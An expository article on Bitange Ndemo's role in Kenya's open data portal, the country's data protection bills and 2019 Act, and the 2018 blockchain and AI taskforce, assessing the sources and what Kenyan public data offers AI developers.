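# Bitange Ndemo on open data, data protection and data sovereignty as foundations for AI

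## Ndemo and the launch of Kenya's open data portal, 2005 to 2011

Bitange Ndemo is a Kenyan academic, diplomat and former civil servant. From 2005 to 2013 he was permanent secretary, the top civil servant, in the Ministry of Information and Communications. He was then a professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Nairobi, chaired a government taskforce on blockchain and AI, and became Kenya's ambassador to Belgium and the European Union. Over those years he has argued that the Kenyan state should publish the data it holds, that law should govern the use of information about people, and that Kenyans and other Africans should keep ownership of the data they generate. He argued for publishing first, without mentioning AI.

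AI developers need data because most of their systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a program that forecasts Kenya's maize harvests, they need years of Kenyan harvest figures. Public bodies often hold such figures. If they publish them in a form that computers can read, for anyone to use and reuse, the figures are open government data. A printed yearbook does not qualify, however widely available, because it is not machine-readable.

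A program that recognises spoken Swahili needs recordings of people talking. These recordings are personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, if somebody could work out who the speakers are. Data protection is the set of legal rules on how others may collect, use, store and share such data. Data sovereignty is the claim that a country, community or person should control the data it generates. On that view, Kenyan speakers, or Kenya, should have a say before a foreign company builds a product from their voices.

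Open data can conflict with data sovereignty and data protection. When a government publishes data for everyone, foreign companies can use it too, and census tables that name households create a privacy problem that county totals do not.

### The fund map of 2005

Ndemo first attempted open data in 2005, six years before the portal launched. According to *Kenya's Open Duka*, Young and Verhulst's case study of a later transparency website, he worked with President Mwai Kibaki's government to map spending by the Constituency Development Fund, using data that had until then been closed. The fund pays for local projects in each parliamentary constituency and was meant to spread resources fairly across the country, but the map showed that it favoured rich areas over areas in greater need. Politicians "were very angry with me", Ndemo recalled in a 2015 interview for the case study, and "within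 a very short time, we pulled down the website".

The evidence for this episode is thin. The vivid details come from Ndemo's own memory ten years later, and Young and Verhulst give no figures for the skew. They call the allocation illicit, but a map of who received how much can show unfairness without showing that anyone broke a law. They also describe Ndemo as a university lecturer at the time, but he became permanent secretary in 2005, so it is unclear in which role he acted.

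The outline of Ndemo's account is still believable. Transparency International's *Kenya champions open data in Africa* (2011) noted that Kenyans had traditionally seen the allocation of the fund as very nepotistic. It welcomed the online publication of the fund's data in 2011 as something that had not been possible before. If Ndemo remembers correctly, it had been possible briefly in 2005, and the obstacle was political.

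### The developers' request

Ndemo spent most of his early years in office on infrastructure. *B. Ndemo CV* (Ndemo, 2021) lists the undersea internet cables into East Africa and the Kenya Open Data Initiative (KODI), the programme behind the portal, as the two projects he notably led. By his account, the cables led to KODI. After the first cable reached Mombasa in 2009, there was a shortage of local content, innovation and applications to make use of the connection.

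In *The story behind Kenya's Open Data*, a column that the blog Haki Pensheni reposted in December 2013, Ndemo (2013) wrote that KODI came out of his meetings with developers. Erik Hersman, a technology entrepreneur in Nairobi, had asked him for at least 40 megabits of broadband for a building on Ngong Road. Ndemo ordered about half of that, but his staff disliked the plan and leaked it to the press, and it collapsed. Hersman went ahead with other backing, and the space became iHub, a well-known meeting place for Kenyan programmers. Ndemo stayed in touch and often gave informal talks, or "fireside chats", to developers, who "challenged me to get data for them to build new applications".

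That is a participant's account, given after he had left office and in only a few sentences of a column on another subject. It is consistent with a country account from the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments make commitments to openness, which says software developers' call for more data was "getting louder" in this period. Centre for Public Impact's *The Kenya Open Data Initiative* attributes the pressure to a different group, the civil society organisation Mzalendo, which campaigned in 2011 for the release of financial data so that citizens could check how the government managed public money. It says Kibaki launched KODI in response to growing pressure of this kind.

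The developers wanted the data to build products, and the campaigners wanted it to monitor officials. Ndemo had to decide which of these purposes to present to the president.

### Winning over Kibaki

He needed the president's support because he had little law to rely on. Article 35 of Kenya's August 2010 constitution gives every citizen a right of access to information held by the state, and to information held by others that is needed to exercise or protect a right. It also says, "The State shall publish and publicise any important information affecting the nation." However, parliament had not yet passed an act setting out how this would work, and the old Official Secrets Act favoured secrecy. A freedom of information bill was still with the cabinet when the portal opened.

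Ndemo therefore bypassed the ministries. According to GISWatch's *Open data and the challenge of transparency*, which relies on Ndemo's account, the team sought authorisation directly from President Kibaki so that bureaucracy and a closed government culture could not derail the project. Ndemo had also gone directly to Kibaki about the undersea cable. In his column, he dated his good standing with the president to a conference in early 2006, where Kibaki was due to leave after opening the proceedings but stayed to hear the ministry's plans.

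This time the president's advisers were a problem. Some thought open data was a kind of WikiLeaks, the website that had become famous for publishing leaked government secrets, and was meant to destabilise the government. Ndemo and several volunteers gave a presentation to Kibaki and the advisers to correct this, and Kibaki then agreed to launch the initiative. This account comes from *Understanding the Kenya Open Data Initiative Trajectory* (Mungai and Van Belle, 2018), which drew on 31 interviews, documents, and nine filmed interviews with members of the original task force.

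According to Mungai and Van Belle, Kibaki approved KODI because Ndemo presented it as a way to create jobs for young people and support innovation, rather than as a transparency and accountability project. They add that the government would otherwise have been more cautious about it. Ndemo may have chosen this framing because he had already learned from the fund map how politicians react to data that embarrass them, but this is an inference that neither he nor Mungai and Van Belle make.

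The newspaper editor Charles Onyango-Obbo, quoted by the Centre for Public Impact, offered another explanation of Kibaki's motives. Kibaki was in his last term, and Onyango-Obbo attributed the decision to the "enlightened malice" of a departing leader happy to leave measures that would constrain his successor. This is a commentator's guess, whereas Mungai and Van Belle drew on interviews.

### Collecting the documents

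The Open Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, later published a task force member's account of collecting the data. Government data was scattered, mostly on paper and occasionally in PDF files, and the original computer files behind the printed tables had apparently disappeared. Ndemo visited his fellow officials in person, asked for the documents and took them away. The team then digitised the contents, checked them as well as it could and uploaded them. Tracey Lane, a World Bank economist, led the data work.

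The task force member concluded that a project like this needs a respected, senior champion who is willing to do the practical work himself. Ndemo was chairman of the Open Institute by 2015, so this praise is not independent, but Mungai and Van Belle also put him at the centre of the initiative. Ministries handed over documents because a permanent secretary came and asked for them, and no rule obliged them to send the next year's figures. Within about a year of the launch, the supply of data was dwindling.

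On the task force's advice, the government used a platform from Socrata, a Seattle company, for the portal. Kenyan developers asked why the contract had not gone to one of them. The government replied that it would happily use a local platform once somebody built one as robust.

### The launch on 8 July 2011

Kibaki launched the portal, opendata.go.ke, on 8 July 2011. The task force member's account gives 8 June, which must be a mistake, since press reports and the official release all give July. The World Bank's *Government of Kenya Releases Data to Public* (2011), a press release issued that day, put attendance at over 2,000. An article by Rushda Majeed, shared on the Kenyan technology mailing list KICTANet in 2013, put it at more than 3,000. Neither explains how the figure was reached. The lower figure dates from the day of the launch, but press releases can be issued before an event starts,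 so "several thousand" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

The first datasets included:

- the 2009 national census
- government spending at national and county level
- Constituency Development Fund budgets, with the status of projects
- the locations of schools, health facilities, and water and electricity infrastructure

Counts of the datasets also vary. GISWatch reports over 160, and the Centre for Public Impact gives both "over 160" and "over 200" on the same page. The licence, which the government adapted from a British one, let anyone copy and distribute the data on a few conditions, such as naming the source.

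Very little of this was secret. The World Bank described the contents in its release as published government data, and Ndemo said that much of it was already available from the World Bank and the United Nations, so it was illogical to keep it from Kenyans. The portal made the figures easier to get and use. Until then, a citizen had to get clearance from a ministry or buy a paper copy from the Government Printer, and then type the numbers into a computer. Publishing the fund data was the bold part, given what had happened in 2005.

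The World Bank provided money and technical expertise for the launch, commissioned Socrata, and added its own Kenyan data to the portal. It had opened its global statistics in April 2010. Mungai and Van Belle call KODI a "donor-government driven" initiative and say that the Bank's main interest was transparency and accountability, which Ndemo had played down with Kibaki. The Kenya ICT Board, a state corporation, managed the portal from day to day. Google turned several datasets into interactive charts and, through partnerships with the National Assembly and the National Council for Law Reporting, put the archives of parliamentary debates and the official gazette online (Google, 2011).

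Ndemo's ministry also put the argument that open data would bring jobs and innovation into practice by offering grants to people who would build something with the data. The best proposals from companies would receive $50,000, and the best from teams and individuals $10,000. It promised at least 30 awards for 2011. The World Bank's *What's special about open data in Kenya?*, a blog post from soon after the launch, counted over a hundred requests from the public for new datasets, including the land registry, the number of fire engines per county, and records that would show whether school funds reached schools.

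Two days after the launch, the EastAfrican's *Kenya allows public online access to govt data* (2011) said that Kenya's open data portal was the first in Africa, and others repeated the claim. It is probably wrong. Young and Verhulst, the Centre for Public Impact and the blogger Hargreaves, in *The Missing Link in Kenya's Open Data Story* (2013), all place Kenya second, after Morocco, and Majeed's article also lists Morocco among the countries with a portal. The claim that Kenya was first in sub-Saharan Africa is better supported. At the time, Ndemo claimed only that the portal was one of the first and largest in sub-Saharan Africa.

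### The reasons Ndemo gave in 2011

The fullest record of Ndemo's case for open data at the time is an interview in Nation's *Kenya frees govt data on the internet*, a newspaper report of the launch. He said that most choices Kenyans made were "not scientific" because the data that could inform them existed but were out of reach. He expected a "knowledge society" to produce a knowledge economy. Other countries were already releasing data for profitable use, he said, and Kenyan colleges produced more than 70,000 graduates a year who could put the data to work. He also argued that fraud thrives where a few people monopolise information, so openness would deter public servants and politicians from it.

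That last reason doesn't fit well with Mungai and Van Belle's account, in which arguments about jobs and innovation persuaded President Kibaki and accountability stayed in the background. Kibaki told the launch audience that citizens could now hold the government accountable. Perhaps the two aims were less separate than Mungai and Van Belle suggest, or perhaps Ndemo felt free to make the riskier argument about accountability in public once he had Kibaki's approval.

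AI was not among Ndemo's reasons. It does not come up in the Nation interview, the World Bank's release, or the column in which he looked back on the project two years later. The applications people had in mind in 2011 were websites and phone apps to help a parent find a school or a patient find the nearest clinic. Personal data did not come up in the interview either, although Kenya had no data protection law at the time, only a draft bill from 2009. Ndemo at most hinted at the question of ownership, in the 2013 column. Writing about a McKinsey report on Africa's internet economy, he warned that it would be absurd to let only foreigners profit from its findings and then complain a few years later that foreign firms dominate.

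## The portal after its launch, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, sixteen months after the launch, Ndemo told Kenya's Sunday Nation that public bodies were supplying too little data. "We are not getting data from organisations because they claim to own it," he said. He included bodies that had collected the data with taxpayers' money. His ministry was drafting a Cabinet memo that would legally oblige ministries and agencies to hand data over. The South African History Archive's notice *Kenya's Open Data Initiative has stalled, says Minister* (2012) records the statement.

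According to the newspaper's headline, Ndemo said the initiative had "hit a dead end". He disputed this a few weeks later on the KICTANet mailing list. In *Journalists Can Save Kenya Open Data Initiative*, Ndemo (2012) wrote that he had predicted a dead end only if the government failed to get more data and build demand for it, and that the journalist had wanted global attention. "We are doing good with open data," he added, and he said his ministry was hiring a scientist and support staff to make the data easier for ordinary people to understand.

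Muraya (2012), in *Kenya open data initiative has hit a dead end, says PS*, forwarded the article's summary to the same list. The wording is garbled, but Ndemo seems to have counted slightly more than 50 new applications when people had expected a boom.

### The law on secrecy and the law on access

Agencies could cite the Official Secrets Act to refuse to release data, because parliament had still not settled the conflict between the act and the 2010 constitution. Mutuku and Mahihu (2014), in *Understanding the Impacts of Kenya Open Data Applications and Services*, a report for iHub's research arm, traced the habit of hoarding information to the act and to colonial practice. No statute yet defined what information citizens could see, what procedure an agency should follow to release it, or what would happen to an agency that refused.

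Fred Matiang'i, who took charge of the ministry in 2013, repeated Ndemo's complaint almost word for word. Daily Nation's *Open Data Initiative being frustrated, says Matiang’i* reports that he blamed the lack of a freedom of information law, without which nobody could force institutions to release data. Agencies could evidently still refuse, whatever had happened to Ndemo's Cabinet memo.

President Uhuru Kenyatta signed the Access to Information Act in August 2016, after a civil society campaign that had begun in 2011. Mungai and Van Belle write that the act resolved the conflict, though they leave open how the government would carry it out. Their claim overstates what the act did for the portal. The act gave people a way to request information and led agencies to designate information officers. In October 2024, for example, a Nakuru resident wrote to the county to ask why a market finished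 in 2022, at a cost of about 47 million shillings, had never opened. The Standard's *Government still withholding critical information to public, report shows* quotes a campaigner who found that citizens were unaware of their right to request information, and that officials didn't know they had to respond.

Ndemo's memo was meant to secure new tables for the national portal every year, which is a different task from answering a letter about one market. Seven years after the act, the government's open data plan still listed the lack of a legal framework among the reasons the portal had failed.

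### The stall and the recovery

Mungai and Van Belle give the fullest account of the portal's middle years. They interviewed 31 people, including staff of the ICT Authority (the successor to the Kenya ICT Board), and reconstructed how the founders won and kept allies. They concede that they relied on accounts of past events and could not observe the process as it happened.

They date the stall from mid-2012 to 2014 and attribute it partly to departures. In 2013 Ndemo left office, and both the ICT Board's chief executive, Paul Kukubo, and the portal's project coordinator resigned, although World Bank funding was still available. Ndemo was still permanent secretary when the supply of data faltered in 2012, so his departure can't explain why the portal first stalled, though it may explain why it stayed stalled.

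Politics probably contributed. According to the Open Government Partnership, the approaching election and the International Criminal Court's Kenyan cases had dominated the national agenda since late 2012. Mutuku and Mahihu also point to the transfer of powers to 47 new county governments, which changed the jobs of many national officials. The Open Institute (2013) saw this transfer as an opportunity because counties building offices from scratch could make open data part of their daily work.

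The portal recovered after its team spent 2014 and part of 2015 visiting agencies to persuade them to publish, much as Ndemo had done in 2011. Active agencies rose from 4 to 31, and datasets from 262 to more than 680. The ICT Authority hired technical staff, brought the former coordinator back as a consultant, and sent "data fellows" into agencies to teach officials how to prepare and publish data. This was before the Access to Information Act, so many agencies released data once somebody asked and helped them, though no law required it.

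Mungai and Van Belle also report that some of the "new" datasets had arrived between 2012 and 2014, but nobody had uploaded them because the portal lacked staff. They don't say how many, but the delay complicates Ndemo's complaint. While two heads of the ministry were blaming agencies for withholding data, their own side had not uploaded some of the data that agencies had sent.

The published counts conflict:

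| Date | Datasets | Public bodies supplying data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 200 | not given | SAHA |
| Mid-2012 | over 430 | not given | SAHA |
| 2014, before the campaign | 262 | 4 | Mungai and Van Belle |
| August 2014 | more than 400 | not given | Mutuku and Mahihu |
| 2015 | over 400 | 26 of more than 83 | Young and Verhulst |
| After the 2014–2015 campaign | more than 680 | 31 | Mungai and Van Belle |

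The apparent fall between 2012 and 2014 may only reflect differences in what counts as one dataset. Mungai and Van Belle's before-and-after figures are better evidence of growth because they come from a single study, but the backlog inflates them.

### Who used the data

The portal had 44 million page views by August 2015 and later reached 54 million, which Mungai and Van Belle say made it the most visited government site in Kenya. One person can account for many page views, so these totals don't show how many people visited. They also don't show whether visitors found what they were looking for or acted on it.

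Linet Kwamboka, the project coordinator, also announced 2.6 million downloads and embeds, or about one for every 17 page views. Downloads and embeds are closer to a measure of use, but they don't show what people did with the data. Jay Bhalla, director of the Open Institute, told Young and Verhulst that his organisation ignored page views for its own transparency site and preferred to track how often other programs used its data, how often people embedded its charts, and how many people asked for missing data.

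Mutuku and Mahihu surveyed 71 people in and around Nairobi, Meru and Nakuru to find out what reached ordinary people. They did not aim for a representative sample. While 62% said they received information on services from the government, only 7%, about five people, had heard of the portal. The researchers had sought out people with some internet access, so national awareness was probably lower.

Mutuku and Mahihu had also planned to study applications from Code4Kenya, a programme that ran from July to November 2012, funded by the World Bank and the Africa Media Initiative. It placed developers in three media companies and a civil society organisation, Twaweza, to build tools using public data. One tool compared schools' exam results, another gathered health data, and a third mapped crime from newspaper reports rather than police records. None of the 71 respondents knew of any of these applications,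 which had appeared at a press conference in early 2013 but never left the test stage and had no support, so the researchers dropped the follow-up study.

In a smaller test with nine people, participants found the government portal hard to navigate and did better with applications that others had built. The researchers also criticised the data as often outdated, badly structured or of little interest. Young and Verhulst cite a 2014 survey in which about half of the education data that users wanted was missing from the portal. That survey came from the same iHub project, so it does not independently confirm the criticism. Mokua, Chiliswa and colleagues offer some separate support in *Investigating the impact of Kenya’s open data initiative on marginalised communities* (2014). In two urban slums and a rural settlement, they found a mismatch between the data people wanted and the data on the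 portal.

### Ndemo's diagnosis

Ndemo gave his own explanation in his September 2015 interview with Young and Verhulst's team. He blamed government statisticians, who wanted to collect and curate data before releasing it and who saw open data enthusiasts as "computer geeks" interfering in their work. He also thought the public was not asking for data: "We must create the demand for data." Journalists, he said, chased headlines and needed training in data science and visualisation to explain the figures to the public.

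Ndemo was largely right that officials guarded their data, but this was only part of the supply problem. Bhalla described similar stonewalling at the Ministry of Lands, whose records were almost fully digital, but Mutuku and Mahihu reported that the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics still worked largely on paper. The bureau also answered to a different ministry from the portal's managers and was building its own data site, so a greater willingness to share among statisticians would not have settled which office was in charge.

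Ndemo's claim about demand is less well supported. People in the surveys wanted government information, and many were getting it elsewhere, but they had no reason to visit this portal. Developers told Mungai and Van Belle that they saw little commercial future in the applications because data came late and, until after 2014, they had no effective way to request more. Steven Adler, then IBM's chief information strategist, took a view closer to Ndemo's. In *African Open Data*, he described a movement across the continent that depended on foreign aid and heroic local leaders, with no institutional commitment from governments.

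Code4Kenya had already tried what Ndemo recommended for journalists. Three media companies hosted its developers, but only Nation Media Group set up a lasting data desk, in mid-2015, with a regular column called Newsplex. The companies were also expected to publicise the portal, but did little more than link to it from their websites. Training seems to have helped where an editor was prepared to pay for a desk afterwards.

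Ndemo said less about maintenance. Mungai (2017), in *Causal mechanisms that enable institutionalisation of open government data in Kenya*, lists planning, coordination and capacity building, along with law, demand and official support, among the things that kept the initiative going. The backlog of 2012 to 2014 was a failure of maintenance, and the portal's later disappearance was largely one too.

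### Offline

By 2018 there was "little to celebrate" in what open data had done for public services, according to a contributor's article in the Daily Nation, *Open Data should help in anti-graft war*. In a later action plan under the Open Government Partnership, the government promised to update the portal regularly between February 2021 and May 2022, though the portal may already have been down by then. The next plan, for 2023 to 2027, describes the portal, opendata.go.ke, as offline "for the last few years" despite efforts to revive it. The plan attributes this to the lack of a legal framework, uncertainty about which institution should host the portal, and a consequent lack of domestic funding.

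That plan contains a new open data commitment, set out in the Open Government Partnership's *Open Data for Development*. The government undertook to:

- require machine-readable budget data by April 2027
- open a budget data portal by July 2025
- publish satellite data by May 2025
- issue a guidebook on open data during 2025
- set up a Data Governance Council by December 2025
- pass a County Statistics Act by July 2027

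The other two milestones concern training for officials and a shared mapping laboratory. None of the eight revives the old portal.

The budget promises address a gap in the law, which requires the government to publish budget documents but not to publish them as data. Civil society groups therefore extract the numbers from PDF files and risk introducing errors. The partnership's reviewers nonetheless rated the commitment's ambition low and its potential for results modest, and warned that neither the budget portal nor the council had funding. Several deadlines have passed, and the reviewers have not yet assessed whether the commitment was completed.

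In *Strengthening Kenya's data ecosystem for AI* (June 2026), the latest account of the portal, Udwadia calls it "now inactive" and adds poor data management to the familiar causes. The ICT Authority's plan for 2024 to 2027 includes reviving the portal, partly to support AI. Nandi and Kilifi counties have their own open data portals, and the agriculture ministry runs one called KilimoSTAT.

### What AI developers can get in 2026

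Udwadia wrote the report for the GSMA, the trade body of mobile network operators, after consulting 43 organisations. The operators hold some of the data in question, so they may benefit from the partnerships with private companies that the report recommends. However, the report's description of public data is detailed and draws on officials as well as companies.

Most public data still needs cleaning, labelling or even digitising before a developer can train a model on it. Offices record dates in different formats, and many departments still publish tables as PDFs. One developer signed a series of non-disclosure agreements with a national ministry and then received the data on "flash discs and hard drives". Access often depends on personal relationships, which can end with a change of county government. Many start-ups therefore collect their own data and do not share it.

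Ndemo criticised statisticians at the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics in 2015, but Udwadia singles out the bureau for working to make its figures open and ready for AI, while most other departments lag behind. The bureau often publishes only totals, which can be too coarse for AI, but it does so to protect confidentiality, which is a good reason for some of the curating that frustrated Ndemo.

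Poor data can also cause harm when officials rely on a model trained on it. Kenya's Social Health Authority used machine learning to predict household incomes and set health insurance contributions. Udwadia cites an investigation that found the authority overcharged the poorest households because the model's training data was outdated and unrepresentative.

Credit scoring shows where the useful data sits. A market trader without collateral or audited accounts has little to show a bank. In alternative credit scoring, a lender trains a model on other traces, such as mobile payments, phone use and past borrowing, and uses the patterns to predict whether the trader will repay. Lenders including Tala, Branch and Numida already work in this way in Kenya, though outsiders generally cannot inspect the datasets behind their models. Udwadia maps the main sources:

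| Data | Who holds it | What blocks its use |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, stock and customer records | The businesses | Mostly on paper; most unlicensed businesses keep none |
| Mobile payments | M-Pesa and other mobile money services | Proprietary; may mix personal and business spending; misses cash |
| Orders and customer reviews | Online marketplaces and social media companies | Proprietary |
| Loan and account histories | Banks, savings cooperatives and informal savings groups | Strict sharing rules; informal groups often lack digital records |
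| Repayments and defaults | Credit reference bureaus | Borrowing from several lenders at once distorts the signal |
| Borrowing from public schemes such as the Hustler Fund | Government programmes | Covers only a small share of businesses |

Even all of this data would give a lender a skewed picture. Women, rural traders and informal businesses leave fewer digital traces, so a lender relying on a model may wrongly refuse them or offer them loans too large to repay. Many owners also avoid sharing records because they fear the tax authorities, although the prospect of credit makes them more willing.

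Reopening opendata.go.ke would do little for this lender. The most valuable records belong to companies or describe identifiable borrowers, and a government could not responsibly publish the borrowers' records. The government could publish better background figures on how many small businesses exist, what they do and how they fare. The last national survey of these businesses was in 2016.

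## Data protection law and the AI taskforce, 2009 to 2026

A data protection law can set terms for how lenders use borrowers' records. Ndemo's ministry drafted such a law in June 2009, two years before the open data portal opened, but Parliament did not pass one until November 2019. By then Ndemo had left office and had chaired a taskforce that wanted the state to build much more using citizens' data.

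### The ministry's bills

Kenya's *Data Protection Bill* (2009), from the Ministry of Information and Communications, proposed rules for personal information processed by computers. Organisations would be allowed to collect this information only if they needed it for a lawful purpose. They would have to tell people what they were collecting and why, keep the information secure, and hold it no longer than necessary. People would be able to see what an organisation held about them and ask for corrections.

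The exceptions were broad. An organisation did not have to tell people it was collecting their information if it reasonably believed that telling them was impracticable or that not telling them would do them no harm. It could also reuse or share information for statistics and research, as long as nobody published it in a form that identified anyone. This second exception would have allowed the census totals on the portal, and might also have let a developer train a model on personal records without asking the people in them.

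The bill's penalties were weak. A person could go to prison for up to three months for obstructing the regulator, lying to it or falsely claiming its authority, but misusing someone's data was not an offence. But the regulator could order an organisation to stop the misuse and pay damages, including for humiliation. The bill had no rules on sending data abroad or on decisions made by computers. In 2011 ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, called the draft "critically limited".

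*The Data Protection Bill, 2012* (2012) filled some of the gaps. It covered paper records as well as computer files, and private as well as public bodies. It made consent a principle of collection, gave people a right to have illegally processed data erased, and made unlawful collection an offence. But it made the rules on consent, notice and storage subject to the law on the intelligence service, and it still had nothing on transfers abroad or automated decisions. It was also carelessly drafted. Two clauses omit the word "not", so read literally, the principles of data protection include keeping information for longer than necessary.

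Both drafts put one commission in charge of privacy and access to information. The ministry did not explain this choice in the notes attached to the bills, but it promised in 2009 and again in 2012 that the law would need no additional public money, and one commission costs less than two. There is also an argument of principle for combining the roles. ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2019), a comment on a later bill, treats privacy and access to information as complementary rights that both help citizens hold powerful bodies to account. If a citizen asks who received public land, for example, somebody has to weigh the public's interest in the names against the recipients' privacy, and a joint commission could consider both.

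Another version of *The Data Protection Bill, 2012* (2012) gave the job to the Commission on Administrative Justice, Kenya's ombudsman. The ombudsman eventually received oversight of access to information, and privacy went to the new Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). The ODPC trained the ombudsman's staff in data protection in August 2025, according to its bulletin (ODPC, 2025).

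It is not clear why the early bills lapsed. The 2009 bill and the first 2012 version relied on a commission that a separate Freedom of Information Act was supposed to create, and parliament passed no access-to-information law until 2016. This was likely an obstacle, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the other 2012 version relied on an existing ombudsman and also failed to become law.

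It is also unclear what Ndemo thought of the bills. The 2009 bill and the first 2012 version carry the name of the minister, Samuel Poghisio, and do not mention Ndemo. No column or speech from those years giving Ndemo's own view of data protection has been found, though he wrote so many newspaper columns that one may exist. In 2009 the ministry described data protection as "crucial for the promotion of e-transactions", which resembles Ndemo's economic case for open data, but the resemblance is not enough to attribute the text to him.

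### Two taskforces in 2018

By 2018 Kenya had two rival data protection bills. The law firm Rödl & Partner suggests in its commentary *Mandatory Registration of all Data Processors Tantamount to an Additional Tax* that a Senate bill "awoke" the ICT ministry, which then set up a taskforce to draft its own. The ministry's bill displaced the Senate's, as the legal scholar Mugambi Laibuta recounts in Sera na Sauti's podcast *Kenya's Digital Rights* (2025).

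Ndemo chaired a different taskforce. Digital Policy Alert's *Distributed Ledgers Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reports that the ICT minister, Joe Mucheru, set it up on 28 February 2018 to advise on AI and distributed ledgers. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many computers hold jointly, so that no single official can quietly change an entry. South Africa Today's *Kenyan taskforce calls for state to regulate AI and blockchain* reported that the 14 members included people from Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, and from IBM's research arm.

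The taskforce had finished by November 2018. In The Standard's *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*, one member, Michael Onyango, spoke of about 150 presentations and a 192-page report. Mucheru did not release it until 25 July 2019, when he remarked that somebody had sued him for withholding it. The published version had 123 pages, and the difference could be due to layout or cuts.

### What Ndemo's taskforce recommended

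The report is the work of the whole taskforce, so it shows what Ndemo was prepared to put his name to, but not which parts he wrote. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* counted 12 recommendations. Several would have had the state or companies handle more personal data:

- a "single source of truth" for government documents and services, built on blockchain and a digital identity called Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili)
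- use of the same identity to open bank accounts, provide credit and distribute farm subsidies
- a blockchain system to protect medical records and record patients' consent
- rewards for patients who share their data for medical research

The medical proposals at least gave patients some control and a share of the benefit. However, a ledger that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with a patient's right to have a false entry corrected or deleted. Engineers can store the records elsewhere and put only a reference on the ledger, but then the ledger no longer guarantees that the records are intact.

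The most detailed account of the report's treatment of AI comes from one of its critics, the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola. In *Old Cracks, New Tech* (2021), a paper for an Oxford University commission on AI, she writes that the taskforce called for permissive regulation. It proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which the state suspends certain laws so that companies can try out uses of AI that those laws might prohibit. It also wanted the government to bring its 2018 cybercrime law into operation. According to South Africa Today, the taskforce's stated aim was regulation that balanced the protection of citizens with private innovation.

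The taskforce named state surveillance, biased systems and mass unemployment among the dangers of AI. It also observed that, because local training data was scarce, many systems had been trained on data from countries unlike Kenya and could give poor or dangerous results in Kenya. It called for more local research in response. The taskforce thus linked Kenyan data directly to AI, which Ndemo had not done when he argued for the portal in 2011.

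At the launch, Ndemo spoke about the benefits. Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war* quotes him as saying that Huduma Namba would create a "trusted identity" and so help solve many problems, including disputed elections. He does not mention privacy there, although the government had collected Kenyans' fingerprints and other data for the scheme a few months earlier, without a data protection law. His ministry's 2009 bill would have barred an agency, with a narrow exception, from giving people an identifier that it knew another agency had already given them. A single number for every public service would have been hard to reconcile with that rule.

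### Technology against corruption

The taskforce identified corruption as the main obstacle to Kenya's development and argued that blockchain and AI could remove it by making transactions transparent and records permanent. Korir (2019) listed this recommendation first in the ministry's account of the launch.

Nyabola thought that this misjudged the problem. She argued that technology serves the intentions of the people who control it, and cited Kenya's 2017 election, in which the mobile networks that the digital system needed were unavailable, there was no alternative, and a key official in charge of the process was murdered. She also pointed to large technology projects, such as the planned city of Konza, that had become burdens on the budget. She thought a vague national plan for AI and blockchain could become another such burden and distract from the misallocation of public money in these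 projects.

Her second objection was about data. The taskforce wanted the government to be the main collector of data and named profit as a desirable result. Some of the health technologies it praised came from university groups that later founded companies, although Kenyans had supplied the data for free.

Some of Nyabola's criticism does not hold up. She writes that the taskforce did not factor in major concerns about privacy, but by her own account it listed surveillance among its main worries. A fairer criticism is that it recommended a central identity system and the suspension of laws despite this worry. Nyabola also describes Huduma Namba as the only recommendation the government had begun to carry out, but the government had started collecting data for it before the report came out, so the taskforce was endorsing an existing project.

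John Walubengo, a lecturer and taskforce member, came closest to a reply, though he wrote before her paper appeared. He defended the report in a 2019 column in the Nation, *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*. He argued that whoever runs a ministry's computers controls the public registers, and that even a junior technician can commit fraud unnoticed. In his view, fraud becomes much harder if several independent systems have to agree on each entry.

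This is a good argument about tampering, but a blockchain doesn't stop an official from entering a false land title in the first place, or politicians from openly deciding to spend money unfairly. Ndemo had encountered the second problem with his fund map in 2005. A blockchain might have kept the map online, but the politicians would still have controlled the budget.

### The Data Protection Act

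President Uhuru Kenyatta signed the Data Protection Act on 8 November 2019. Nyabola writes that a lawsuit against Huduma Namba forced the government to pass it hastily. The lawsuit probably hastened the vote, but the bill predated it. Techweez's *Review Kenya Data Protection Bill* (2018) discussed a revised draft in November 2018, a month before Huduma Namba had a basis in law. Another influence was the scandal over a British consultancy that had harvested data on millions of Facebook users, which Global Voices' *Kenya now has a data protection law* (2019) gives as part of the background.

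The act closely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as World Privacy Forum's *Kenya follows the path of European-style Data Protection* shows by comparing the two laws' principles. The clearest example of how the act works is the case of the market trader whose phone records a lender wants to use in a credit-scoring model.

The lender first needs a lawful ground under section 30, such as the trader's consent, a contract with the trader, a legal duty, a public task or research. The lender's legitimate interests also count, unless the harm to the trader makes the use unwarranted. The lender must also collect the data for a specific purpose and take no more than it needs. A firm that gathers call logs to assess a loan can't simply reuse them to build an unrelated product.

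The trader has the right to find out how the lender uses her data, to see that data, to object to its use, and to have false or misleading data corrected or deleted. The duty to inform people matters because they can only use these rights if they know that a lender holds data about them.

Section 31 requires the lender to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The lender must describe what it plans to do and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out how it will reduce them.

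Section 35 of the act also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by computer if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. When an exception applies, the organisation must still notify the person, who can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that does not rest on the computer alone. A trader refused a loan could use this right, and so perhaps could a household overcharged because of the Social Health Authority's model. EY (2026) reports that Kenya's AI Bill would expressly require the same safeguards for significant automated decisions and make operators of high-risk AI systems report on compliance every year.

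If the lender stores its data on a foreign company's servers, it must be able to show that suitable safeguards exist or rely on another permitted reason, such as the need to perform a contract. For sensitive data, such as health records, it needs both the person's consent and safeguards. The first draft of the 2018 bill would have required all Kenyans' data to stay in Kenya, according to Techweez, but the drafters dropped that rule.

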